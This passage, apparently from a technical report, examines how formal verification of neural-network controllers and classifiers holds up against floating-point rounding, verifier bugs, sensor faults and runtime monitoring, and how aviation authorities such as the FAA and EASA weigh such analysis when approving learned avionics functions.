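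The design is persuasive because it changes only the supposed cause in the training, but it concerns one older research model. A broader 2026 comparison by Zhang and colleagues found that physics-based forecasts outperformed AI forecasts of record-breaking extremes. In August 2026, Hassanzadeh and colleagues still listed such events among the known failures of AI weather models and suggested that the missing small scales may be partly responsible. DWD's forecasters can compare AICON with ICON every day. If ICON predicts a record storm and AICON predicts a weaker one, AICON's good average score is a poor reason to prefer its forecast.

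## Checking that the analysis fits the system that runs

A mathematically correct analysis can be wrong about the running system if its equations differ from the program, sensors or machine in use. These differences range from the rounding of a single number to a wall that a sensor doesn't detect.

### Rounding

Most verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact, but a computer stores each one with a limited number of digits. Double precision, the standard 64-bit format, can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, but only the even ones just above it. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 therefore rounds back to 2⁵³, and

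(2⁵³ + 1) + 1 = 2⁵³, but 2⁵³ + (1 + 1) = 2⁵³ + 2.

The rounded result of a sum depends on the order of addition, and a network may add up thousands of products in each layer. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, note that ONNX, the usual file format for verification, does not specify this order. Graphics processors split the additions among many units, and software may switch algorithms depending on the workload. The same file can therefore give slightly different outputs on two computers.

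Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, even though the verifier computes with rounding. It is practically sound if its bounds contain whatever the deployed program computes. In the example above, a verifier that adds 1 + 1 first gets 2⁵³ + 2 without any rounding, so it can return that single number as a theoretically sound bound. A program that adds from left to right returns 2⁵³, which is outside the bound.

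Szász and colleagues prove that interval analysis and its variants, which verifiers use to achieve theoretical soundness, do not guarantee practical soundness. They also argue that practical soundness takes much more computation. One reason may be the number of possible orders of addition, since even ten numbers can be added in pairs in more than 34 million ways.

Researchers tested existing tools by building networks that detect features of the computer they run on, such as the order and precision of its calculations, and behave differently in deployment. These networks misled every verifier tested, which covered several well-known methods. The result matters most to a buyer who doesn't trust the network's supplier. The test did not measure how often rounding invalidates a proof about an honestly trained network.

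Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false guarantees from a certifier that had its own computer-checked proof. The certifier had declared that small changes to certain images could not alter an ordinary network's answer, but for some images they could, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic. The changes were far too small to matter in practice when the network used 32-bit numbers, but some were large enough to matter with 16-bit numbers, which many devices use to save time and power.

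Rounding can also break a property that looks obvious. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic the function returns 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger x. For the larger x, the denominator is just above 16, where the gaps between representable numbers double, and it rounds up.

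### Proofs that allow for rounding

Engineers can bound the rounding error and require the property to hold with that much to spare. Murray does this for image classifiers. Let m be the margin by which the winning class outscores a rival, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of this margin. In exact arithmetic, a change of size r cannot alter the answer if m > Lr. With rounding, the condition becomes

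m > Lr + E₁ + E₂,

where E₁ bounds the rounding error for the original image and E₂ bounds it for any changed image. To find these bounds, Murray follows the error from layer to layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most some factor α and adds new rounding error of at most β.

The new condition rejected all the misleading examples, but it also certified fewer ordinary test images.

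| Images | Certified in exact arithmetic | Certified in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.7% | 95.5% |
| Clothing | 83.7% | 82.2% |
| Small colour photographs | 46.1% | 18.9% |

Results are worst for the photographs because each contains 3,072 numbers, compared with 784 for the other images, and longer sums can accumulate more error. If one operation has a relative error of at most u, a sum of n products can have a relative error of about n × u. For n = 3,072, this bound is about 0.0002 in 32-bit arithmetic but 1.5 in 16-bit arithmetic, which is too large to be useful. Murray's method certified no ordinary test images in 16-bit arithmetic, the format in which rounding is most dangerous. The method also does not cover smooth activations or hardware that does not follow the standard rounding rules.

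Integer networks avoid part of the problem by replacing the weights and signals with whole numbers, usually of 8 bits. Whole numbers give the same sum in any order, as long as the total doesn't exceed the largest number the computer can store. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a sound and complete verification method for such networks, based on integer programming. Engineers have to apply it to the integer version itself, because a property of the original network may not hold after the conversion.

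Papers differ on whether it is practical to account for rounding when verifying a network. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) proves that, for the usual linear specifications, verifying a quantised network is in NP, as it is with exact numbers. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) calls the existing remedies for rounding, including integer networks, far too inefficient for practical use. Both can be right, since a problem's complexity class gives little indication of how long it takes to verify a particular network.

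Integer arithmetic also makes it easier to check whether two computers produce the same output. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a test that runs an integer network twice on the same input and records a digital fingerprint of the output. An engineer could compare the fingerprint from the laboratory with one from the vehicle to detect a difference, but matching fingerprints would confirm agreement only for the inputs tried.

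The most direct approach is to analyse the deployed code, with its exact order of operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small neural-network programs with known answers, allowing 15 minutes of processor time for each program. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly. CBMC solved the most, 371, but reported 121 violations that did not exist. PeSCo declared ten faulty programs safe, which is a more dangerous mistake. ESBMC made no mistakes but solved only 162, and its 2026 version solved 114. On average, the tools solved fewer than 10% of the programs in every category of complete networks, so this approach currently suits single layers better than whole controllers.

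Matching the analysis to the deployed system is simpler when the system has few inputs. Engineers could run Bak and Tran's check of rounded inputs on the aircraft's own computer. If the aircraft rounded its inputs in the same way, the check would use the deployed system's arithmetic.

### Errors in the verifier

Programming mistakes can also make a verifier give wrong answers. These mistakes are hard to notice on difficult problems, where no other tool finds a proof or a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests for them with 26 small networks, trained to have 206 known counterexamples that standard searches fail to find. If a verifier claims to have proved a property that one of these counterexamples violates, it must have a fault.

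Tests with hidden counterexamples exposed faults in three leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. On one network with nine such counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported, in one of their two modes, that all nine false properties were proved. Both tools relied on the same library, which was written as if the windows in an averaging layer never overlap. When they did overlap, it gave wrong bounds without a warning. Repeating a proof with a second tool that used the same library would not have exposed the fault. The library's developers have since fixed it.

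A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but rounding complicates the check. Earlier editions of the verification competition VNN-COMP allowed a small tolerance, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct for the same problem. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input to meet the specification exactly and ran each counterexample in a fixed version of the software. If the output met the conditions for a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

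Proofs can be checked too if the verifier outputs a certificate that a much simpler program, the proof checker, can confirm. The certificate lists the cases the verifier considered and gives a short calculation that rules out a violation in each. In the running example, suppose the claim is that the next state, 0.5x, never exceeds 0.6 when x is at most 1. A violation would require 0.5x > 0.6, and therefore x > 1.2, which contradicts the limit on x.

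- If the first neuron is on, x is between 0 and 1. Multiplying x ≤ 1 by 0.5 gives 0.5x ≤ 0.5, which rules out a violation.
- If it is off, x ≤ 0. Multiplying by 0.5 gives 0.5x ≤ 0, which also rules it out.

The certificate needs only the two cases and the multiplier 0.5. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, multiplies and compares the results, without searching.

The time to check one such calculation is proportional to its size, according to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025). The total time depends mainly on the number of cases, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that a way to produce short proofs for every true property would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open question in complexity theory. According to the same paper, if a check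 fails, the user receives a warning and another solver can supply a new proof for that case.

The checker must also be reliable. Marabou's original checker computes with rounded numbers. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents a slower version that uses exact arithmetic and runs inside a theorem prover, which can also be used to prove the checker correct. Proving a whole verifier correct is much less realistic, since a mature verifier is a complex library for several platforms, as *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes.

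A checked certificate would remove a weak point in the vancomycin proof, which accepted Marabou's answer as an axiom, but the rounding problem would remain if the certificate describes a network with exact numbers. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) brings the network, finite-precision arithmetic and certificate checks together in one theorem prover, Lean. Calculations on a graphics processor still go through code outside Lean, so engineers have to trust that code or test it separately.

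### What happened when the racing car drove

In the racing car study by Ivanov and colleagues, sensor errors caused far more problems than rounding. The proof that the car would stay 30 centimetres from the walls used only 21 of the 1,081 laser beams in a lidar scan, because the number of possible combinations of walls and beams grew too quickly to include every beam. About a tenth of the verification time was spent on the network, and most of the rest on the car and its sensor.

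Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve controllers with 21 beams each and obtained proofs for seven. The verifier ran out of time on four and crashed on one. They then drove the car ten times with each controller, first with most of the corridor's reflective surfaces covered and then with the surfaces exposed. Adding up their results gives the following totals.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
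|---|---|---|
| Seven with a proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

If the model had been accurate, the controllers with a proof would have driven safely every time. Ivanov and colleagues attribute even the crashes in the covered corridor to faulty laser readings they could not eliminate. In that corridor, the controllers without a proof did almost exactly as well as those with one, so the totals do not support the researchers' conclusion that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving there. A failed proof attempt does not mean that a controller is unsafe.

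In the exposed corridor, the training algorithm was a much better predictor of safe driving than the proof. Six controllers trained with the algorithm TD3 drove safely in 54 of 60 runs, while six trained with an older algorithm, DDPG, did so in 22 of 60, even though two of the DDPG controllers had proofs.

The proofs failed because a reflected beam makes a wall look like open space. The network then receives a combination of distances that the lidar model could not produce from the car's position, so the proof does not cover its response. In simulations with five beams missing near the turn, one controller with a proof was safe in 24% of runs, and two others were safe in 75% and 83%. Ivanov and colleagues tried to train a controller that could handle these faults but failed.

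Adding random noise to the sensor model would not necessarily have helped. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) uses a later model of the same car. The basic version of that model adds uniform noise to each beam. This describes small measurement errors reasonably well, but the reading for a missing beam can be wrong by several metres, and several neighbouring beams can fail together.

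### Comparing predictions with recordings

Engineers can test a model against recordings of the hardware. For each recorded step, they compute the set of next states reachable in the model from the measured state and check whether it contains the measured next state. In the running example with a disturbance of up to 0.1, a state of 1 must lead to a state between 0.4 and 0.6. If the hardware reaches 0.7 and the measurement is accurate, the assumed disturbance is too small, and engineers must raise the limit to at least 0.2 and repeat the proof.

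This kind of comparison can find modeling errors, such as ignoring the delayed response of the reaction wheels on the satellite InnoCube. A model in which the wheels respond immediately would fail the comparison at the first step of the delay.

Even if every recorded step fits the analysis, later steps may not. Suppose engineers record 999 errors and use the largest as the limit in their proof. If the next error comes from the same conditions and all orderings are equally likely, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the largest so far. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so its error would exceed the limit about 36 times an hour on average. The limit therefore needs to be larger than the largest recorded error.

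The recordings must also include the conditions in which the system will work. Recordings from the covered corridor would have made the racing car's lidar model look fairly accurate, and they would have contained few of the errors that later caused most of the crashes.

### Monitors in operation

A monitor is a separate program that checks, while the system runs, whether the assumptions of a proof still hold. It might check that each input is within the range the verifier covered, or that each measured state is within the set predicted one step earlier.

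If the monitor raises an alarm whenever an error exceeds the largest of 999 recorded ones, the calculation above gives about 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring three such errors in a row would reduce this to about one false alarm in 28,000 hours if errors were independent. Real errors tend to cluster, so the rate would be higher.

Waiting for three errors also delays the response. The racing car travels about 70 centimetres in three control steps at full speed. If it is heading towards a wall at an angle of 20 degrees, it gets about 25 centimetres closer in that time, which uses up most of its 30-centimetre margin.

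The TaxiNet study by Păsăreanu and colleagues included a monitor based on neuron activity. The published figures imply that about two-thirds of the wrong headings still passed the monitor, and that roughly 40% of the images it rejected had a correct heading. The monitor also covered errors in position, so judging it by heading alone understates its value.

Murray's certifier could serve as a stricter monitor, since it takes only about a millisecond per image. It would flag every image it could not certify in 32-bit arithmetic: 4.5% of the digits, 18% of the clothing images and 81% of the photographs. The certifier's bounds are conservative, so many of these could be false alarms on images that the network classifies reliably.

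No threshold can detect a fault that looks like a normal reading. When a laser beam reflects off a shiny wall near a turn, the reading resembles that of an open corridor, which is normal there. A monitor could detect the fault if it had the car's position from another source, but the controller had only lidar. Similarly, a monitor that relied on the InnoCube satellite's gyroscope could not detect the gyroscope's drift.

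A monitor can also detect a real fault too late. In the simulated failure of NASA's F-15, the load on the aircraft kept rising after the monitor had disconnected the network. The engineers then added a limiter, which did not have to detect the fault first or depend on an accurate model of the network.

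## Using the analysis as evidence for approval

An aviation authority has to accept the evidence for a neural network that affects safety before an aircraft may carry it. The amount of evidence required depends on the harm a failure could do. Engineers give each function one of five development assurance levels. According to The Air Current, these run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety.

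### What the authorities ask for

For ordinary software, engineers write down requirements, trace the code to them and test that the code meets each one. They must also examine invalid inputs, degraded sensor data and failed equipment, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. Cofer (2023), of the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, calls tracing irrelevant for a neural network because no weight or neuron represents a design choice made to meet a requirement.

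The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests questions that authorities can ask applicants instead. They cover the system's purpose and limits, the choice of training data, the human's role and the detection of problems after deployment. Mathematical analysis mainly helps answer the question of how the developer verified that the network performs well, copes with disturbances and generalises to inputs that were not in its training data.

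The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a more technical list. It expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the finished network and show that the deployed system meets them, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer). The last column of the table adds the kind of analysis that could help with each characteristic.

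| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible contribution of analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the data used to build the model | Little, since engineers can measure it directly |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the intended operating conditions | Proved limits on the outputs |
| Expected error | Statistical error in use | Generalisation bounds |
| Confidence | Statistical measure of how good an output is | Bounds with a stated probability |
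| Sensitivity | Change in output when an input changes | Lipschitz constants and robustness proofs |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | A search for regions where data are too sparse to support a proof |

### Why full test coverage proves little

Engineers commonly judge software tests by structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. If a program has a special instruction for altitudes below 500 feet, tests at higher altitudes never run it, and coverage stays below 100%. In a neural network, every input passes through every neuron. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can therefore give 100% coverage.

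A stricter measure might require each neuron to be on in one test and off in another. That would not be enough either. Add three neurons to the running example:

u = −0.7 ReLU(x) + 0.7 ReLU(−x) + 10 ReLU(x − 0.5) − 20 ReLU(x − 0.6) + 10 ReLU(x − 0.7).

At x = 2, the new terms are 15, −28 and 13, which cancel, so u is −1.4 as before. At x = −2, they are all zero and u is 1.4. These two tests turn every neuron on once and off once, and both outputs are correct. But at x = 0.6, the new terms add 1, so the network returns 0.58 instead of −0.42. The next state is 1.2 × 0.6 + 0.58 = 1.3, so the deviation more than doubles. A verifier that checked every x between −2 and 2 would find the fault.

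DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires engineers to measure structural coverage and trace the code to detailed requirements at levels A to C, but not at level D. A neural network is therefore much easier to introduce in a level D function.

### The cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace chose such a function for its first attempt. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests a good altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs far more computation. In *Certifying the Future*, Evans (2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins told an industry conference that the function offered pilots nothing new and that its purpose was to test the route to certification. Collins worked on this with the FAA for over a year.

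Collins submitted a paper to the FAA with three kinds of evidence:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it has to work;
- the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure;
- test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the requirements of the function.

The two sides then agreed on a means of compliance, an accepted way of showing that a product meets a regulation. The FAA recorded it in an approved issue paper, a document for questions that existing guidance does not settle. The agreement applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for aircraft equipment.

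The published list of evidence contains no formal proof. Such issue papers are generally confidential, so Collins may have supplied a proof privately, but Cofer, who works at Collins and has long promoted formal methods, would probably have mentioned it in the article. The case is good evidence that the FAA will consider a small learned function under its existing process, but not that it will accept a proof about a network in place of tests.

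Approving the method also does not approve a product that uses it. Neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor Evans reports that the FAA has authorised equipment containing the network or that pilots are using it. On the public record, the adviser is an industrial function that has an agreed route to approval but is not in service.

The network had to meet all the requirements of its level, even though it was only one part of a larger system. US manufacturers worry more about requirements being too strict. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Statement on AI/ML for Aviation* argues that machine learning should not face higher safety requirements than a conventional system with the same risk. This principle is reasonable, but it does not settle what evidence to require. Above level D, conventional evidence includes coverage and tracing, and a network needs other evidence in their place.

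### The European route

EASA started with general guidance instead of a trial. The second issue of its concept paper on AI, from March 2024, sets objectives for "learning assurance", the evidence that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected. One of these objectives, LM-04, is to provide quantifiable generalisation bounds. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's initial policy, which was to reject applications with a learned component at level A or B and to accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples.

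In response to the European Union's AI Act, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07) on 10 November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and are not yet in force. AVweb reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A further proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

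EASA's newest proposal appears to be less restrictive about the most critical functions than its initial policy. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a guide on a website about drone rules, says the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and gives assurance levels from AL2 to AL6. In the existing scale for air traffic software, AL1 corresponds to level A and AL2 to level B. If EASA uses the same scale here, the exclusion has narrowed from levels A and B to level A alone. According to the guide, the proposal also excludes systems that keep learning in use, which would rule out networks like those on NASA's F-15. The guide is a secondary source, though, and EASA may change the text after the comments.

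In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules) and "Level 3" applications, in which the person in charge may be remote or absent. The numbered levels describe the human's role, not the harm a failure could do, so adding Level 3 does not by itself allow neural networks at levels A and B.

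European and American bodies are also writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which was due in mid-2026. Its first version covers only levels C and D. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network and gives too little weight to the finished network. Mathematical analysis would have a larger role if the FAA prevailed, because such analysis examines the finished network.

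Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first European approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's account of its work for a conference in September 2026 describes AI in aircraft as something applicants are exploring, and mentions no approval. AVweb's report from the same month doesn't mention one either, so EASA had probably granted none by then.

### A generalisation bound with numbers

Suppose that a finished network gives an unacceptable answer in an unknown fraction p of the cases it meets in operation. Engineers test it on n new cases, drawn independently from the same conditions, and it fails in a fraction q of them. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that q is lower than p by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this probability to 5% gives, with 95% confidence,

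p ≤ q + √(ln 20/(2n)).

For 10,000 cases the square root is about 0.012. If the network failed in 0.2% of the tests, its true failure rate is at most about 1.4%.

This bound requires cases that played no part in training. Learning theory also offers bounds based on the training data themselves, but these have to allow for the fact that training chose the network because it did well on those data. One way is to demand that the bound hold for every network that training could have produced. A network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000 possible versions. Adding up the probability of a misleading result over all of them gives

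p ≤ q + √((16,000 ln 2 + ln 20)/(2n)).

| Data | Number of cases | Added to the observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| New test cases | 10,000 | 1.2 percentage points |
| Training cases | 10,000 | 74 percentage points |
| Training cases | 1 million | 7.4 percentage points |
| Training cases | 55 million | 1 percentage point |

With a million weights and 10,000 training cases, the added term is far above 100%, so the bound holds for any network. More refined bounds give less weight to networks that training is unlikely to reach, and some are much tighter.

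A developer could meet the demand for a quantified bound with a number that carries no information. Testing on new cases avoids this problem, and for the cruise-level adviser these should be easy to produce because the original algorithm can supply the right answer for any input. About 15,000 new cases give the same one-point margin as 55 million training cases. Bounds from training data are loosest when data are too scarce to set some aside for testing, which is also when such bounds are most attractive.

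Test-based bounds hold only if operation resembles the test, so new routes or a different aircraft would weaken them. They also cannot reach the failure rate that aviation requires for its most critical functions, which is less than once in a billion hours ("extremely improbable"). By the rule of 3/n used earlier for driverless cars, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The requirement applies to the whole system, so an independent backup can help meet it, but engineers then have to show that the network and the backup will not fail together.

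The EASA-funded MLEAP project, which ended in 2024, studied data selection, robustness and guarantees of generalisation. According to EASA (2024), the project identified and assessed some methods and tools. There is still no list of accepted ones. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA sets objectives but that no regulatory guidelines specify the tools and methods for meeting them.

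### Proofs on industrial networks

For a network with few inputs, a proof can bound the error without using probabilities. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes how Collins did this for an avionics function. The engineers divide the input space into regions and use a verifier to try to prove that the error stays below a threshold throughout each one. Where the proof fails, they generate more data and divide the region further.

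A hypothetical example shows how data and proof can be combined to bound a network's error. Suppose the reference algorithm gives an altitude of 36,000 feet at the centre of a region, and its answer changes by at most 200 feet per tonne of aircraft weight. If the region extends one tonne in each direction, the right answer lies between 35,800 and 36,200 feet. If the verifier proves that the network's output lies between 35,900 and 36,150 feet, the error is at most 350 feet anywhere in the region. The network therefore meets a threshold of 500 feet, but proving a threshold of 300 feet would require smaller regions.

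The result depends on the limit of 200 feet per tonne. If the reference answer jumps from one flight level to the next, no such limit exists at the jump, and a region containing the jump may fail however small the region is. The number of regions also multiplies with each added input, as it does when engineers split a set of starting states.

ForMuLA, a joint project of EASA and Collins that reported in April 2023, applied formal methods to a network with a less critical task, estimating how long a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground. EASA reports that formal methods, together with statistical techniques, helped to check the quality of the data, the network's stability and robustness, and whether it behaved as intended. For example, stronger signs of wear should never lengthen the predicted life. The project concluded that the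 tools needed further development before they could handle larger networks and more inputs. ForMuLA showed that proofs can address several of EASA's objectives, but it was a demonstration and did not lead to an approval.

A second practical difficulty is describing the operational design domain accurately. In the 2026 talk *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Cong Liu explained that engineers usually take the range of each input in the training data and allow every combination of values within those ranges. Sensor readings in an aircraft are strongly correlated, so many of these combinations never occur. For example, air pressure falls with altitude, so a counterexample with sea-level pressure at 40,000 feet is useless to a certification authority.

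Liu's remedy is the convex hull of the data, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every data point. Suppose two inputs, a and b, each run from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1. The separate ranges form a square, while the hull is a diagonal band with 19% of the square's area. Two linear inequalities, a − b ≤ 0.1 and b − a ≤ 0.1, cut the square down to the band, and leading verifiers accept such conditions directly. Liu reports that the approach was effective on industrial-scale aerospace networks.

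A smaller domain makes a proof easier, but the proof covers less. A rare but possible combination that is missing from the data may lie outside the hull, where the proof does not apply. An authority should therefore ask for a physical reason why the excluded combinations cannot occur, or for a monitor that detects them in flight.

### Should a proof replace tests?

In certification, "credit" means that the authority accepts one activity in place of another. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, already allows proofs to replace some tests of ordinary software. The most common proof about a neural network is of local robustness, meaning that small changes around a chosen input cannot change the output by more than a stated amount. The argument for giving such a proof credit is that it covers infinitely many inputs, while each test covers one. For the ACAS Xu networks, a systematic search found whole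 classes of collision that random simulation had missed.

But the regions that local proofs cover can be tiny. If a network has four inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and each proof allows every input to change by up to 0.01 in either direction, one proof covers at most 0.02⁴ of the input space. 10,000 proofs then cover at most 0.16% of it, and covering all of it would take at least 6.25 million. Full coverage may be feasible for a compact network, but not for one that receives images.

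A network can also pass robustness checks without being correct. A cruise-level adviser that always recommended 35,000 feet would pass every one. A good adviser has to change its recommendation somewhere in its input range, and a check that covers inputs on both sides of that change will fail even though the network is correct.

A robustness proof could reasonably replace tests that slightly change inputs within the region it covers, once engineers have allowed for rounding and hardware differences. It should not replace tests of accuracy or tests on the aircraft's own computer. A proof that limits the error against a trusted reference over the whole domain, as in Clavière's method, deserves more credit because it addresses correctness as well as robustness.

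*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) rejects formal proof for modern networks in favour of statistical certification. It argues that because exact verification is NP-complete, formal methods are intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. However, the 2026 verification competition showed that worst-case hardness does not set a fixed limit on network size. The argument is much stronger for proofs that cover every image a large camera network might receive, and it hardly affects a compact network with a few inputs. A sensible application for approval would use proofs for the worst case and statistics for the failure rate in normal use.

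### Cars and process plants

Standards outside aviation are clearer about the role of formal methods. Fink and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, and ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks in any industry, both recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. They also recommend that a safety engineer derive a general requirement from a risk analysis, a control engineer turn it into a concrete limit, and a specialist in formal methods write that limit in a form a verifier can check.

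Recommending an analysis does not make it a condition of approval. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, so they can put a car on sale without an authority first accepting a proof.

The process-plant standard, IEC 61511, still excludes neural networks from safety functions. A network such as CERN's cooling-tower controller could regulate normal operation, provided that a conventional system shut the plant down in an emergency. The safety case would then depend on the shutdown system, and a proof about the network would do more to prevent needless shutdowns than to prevent accidents.
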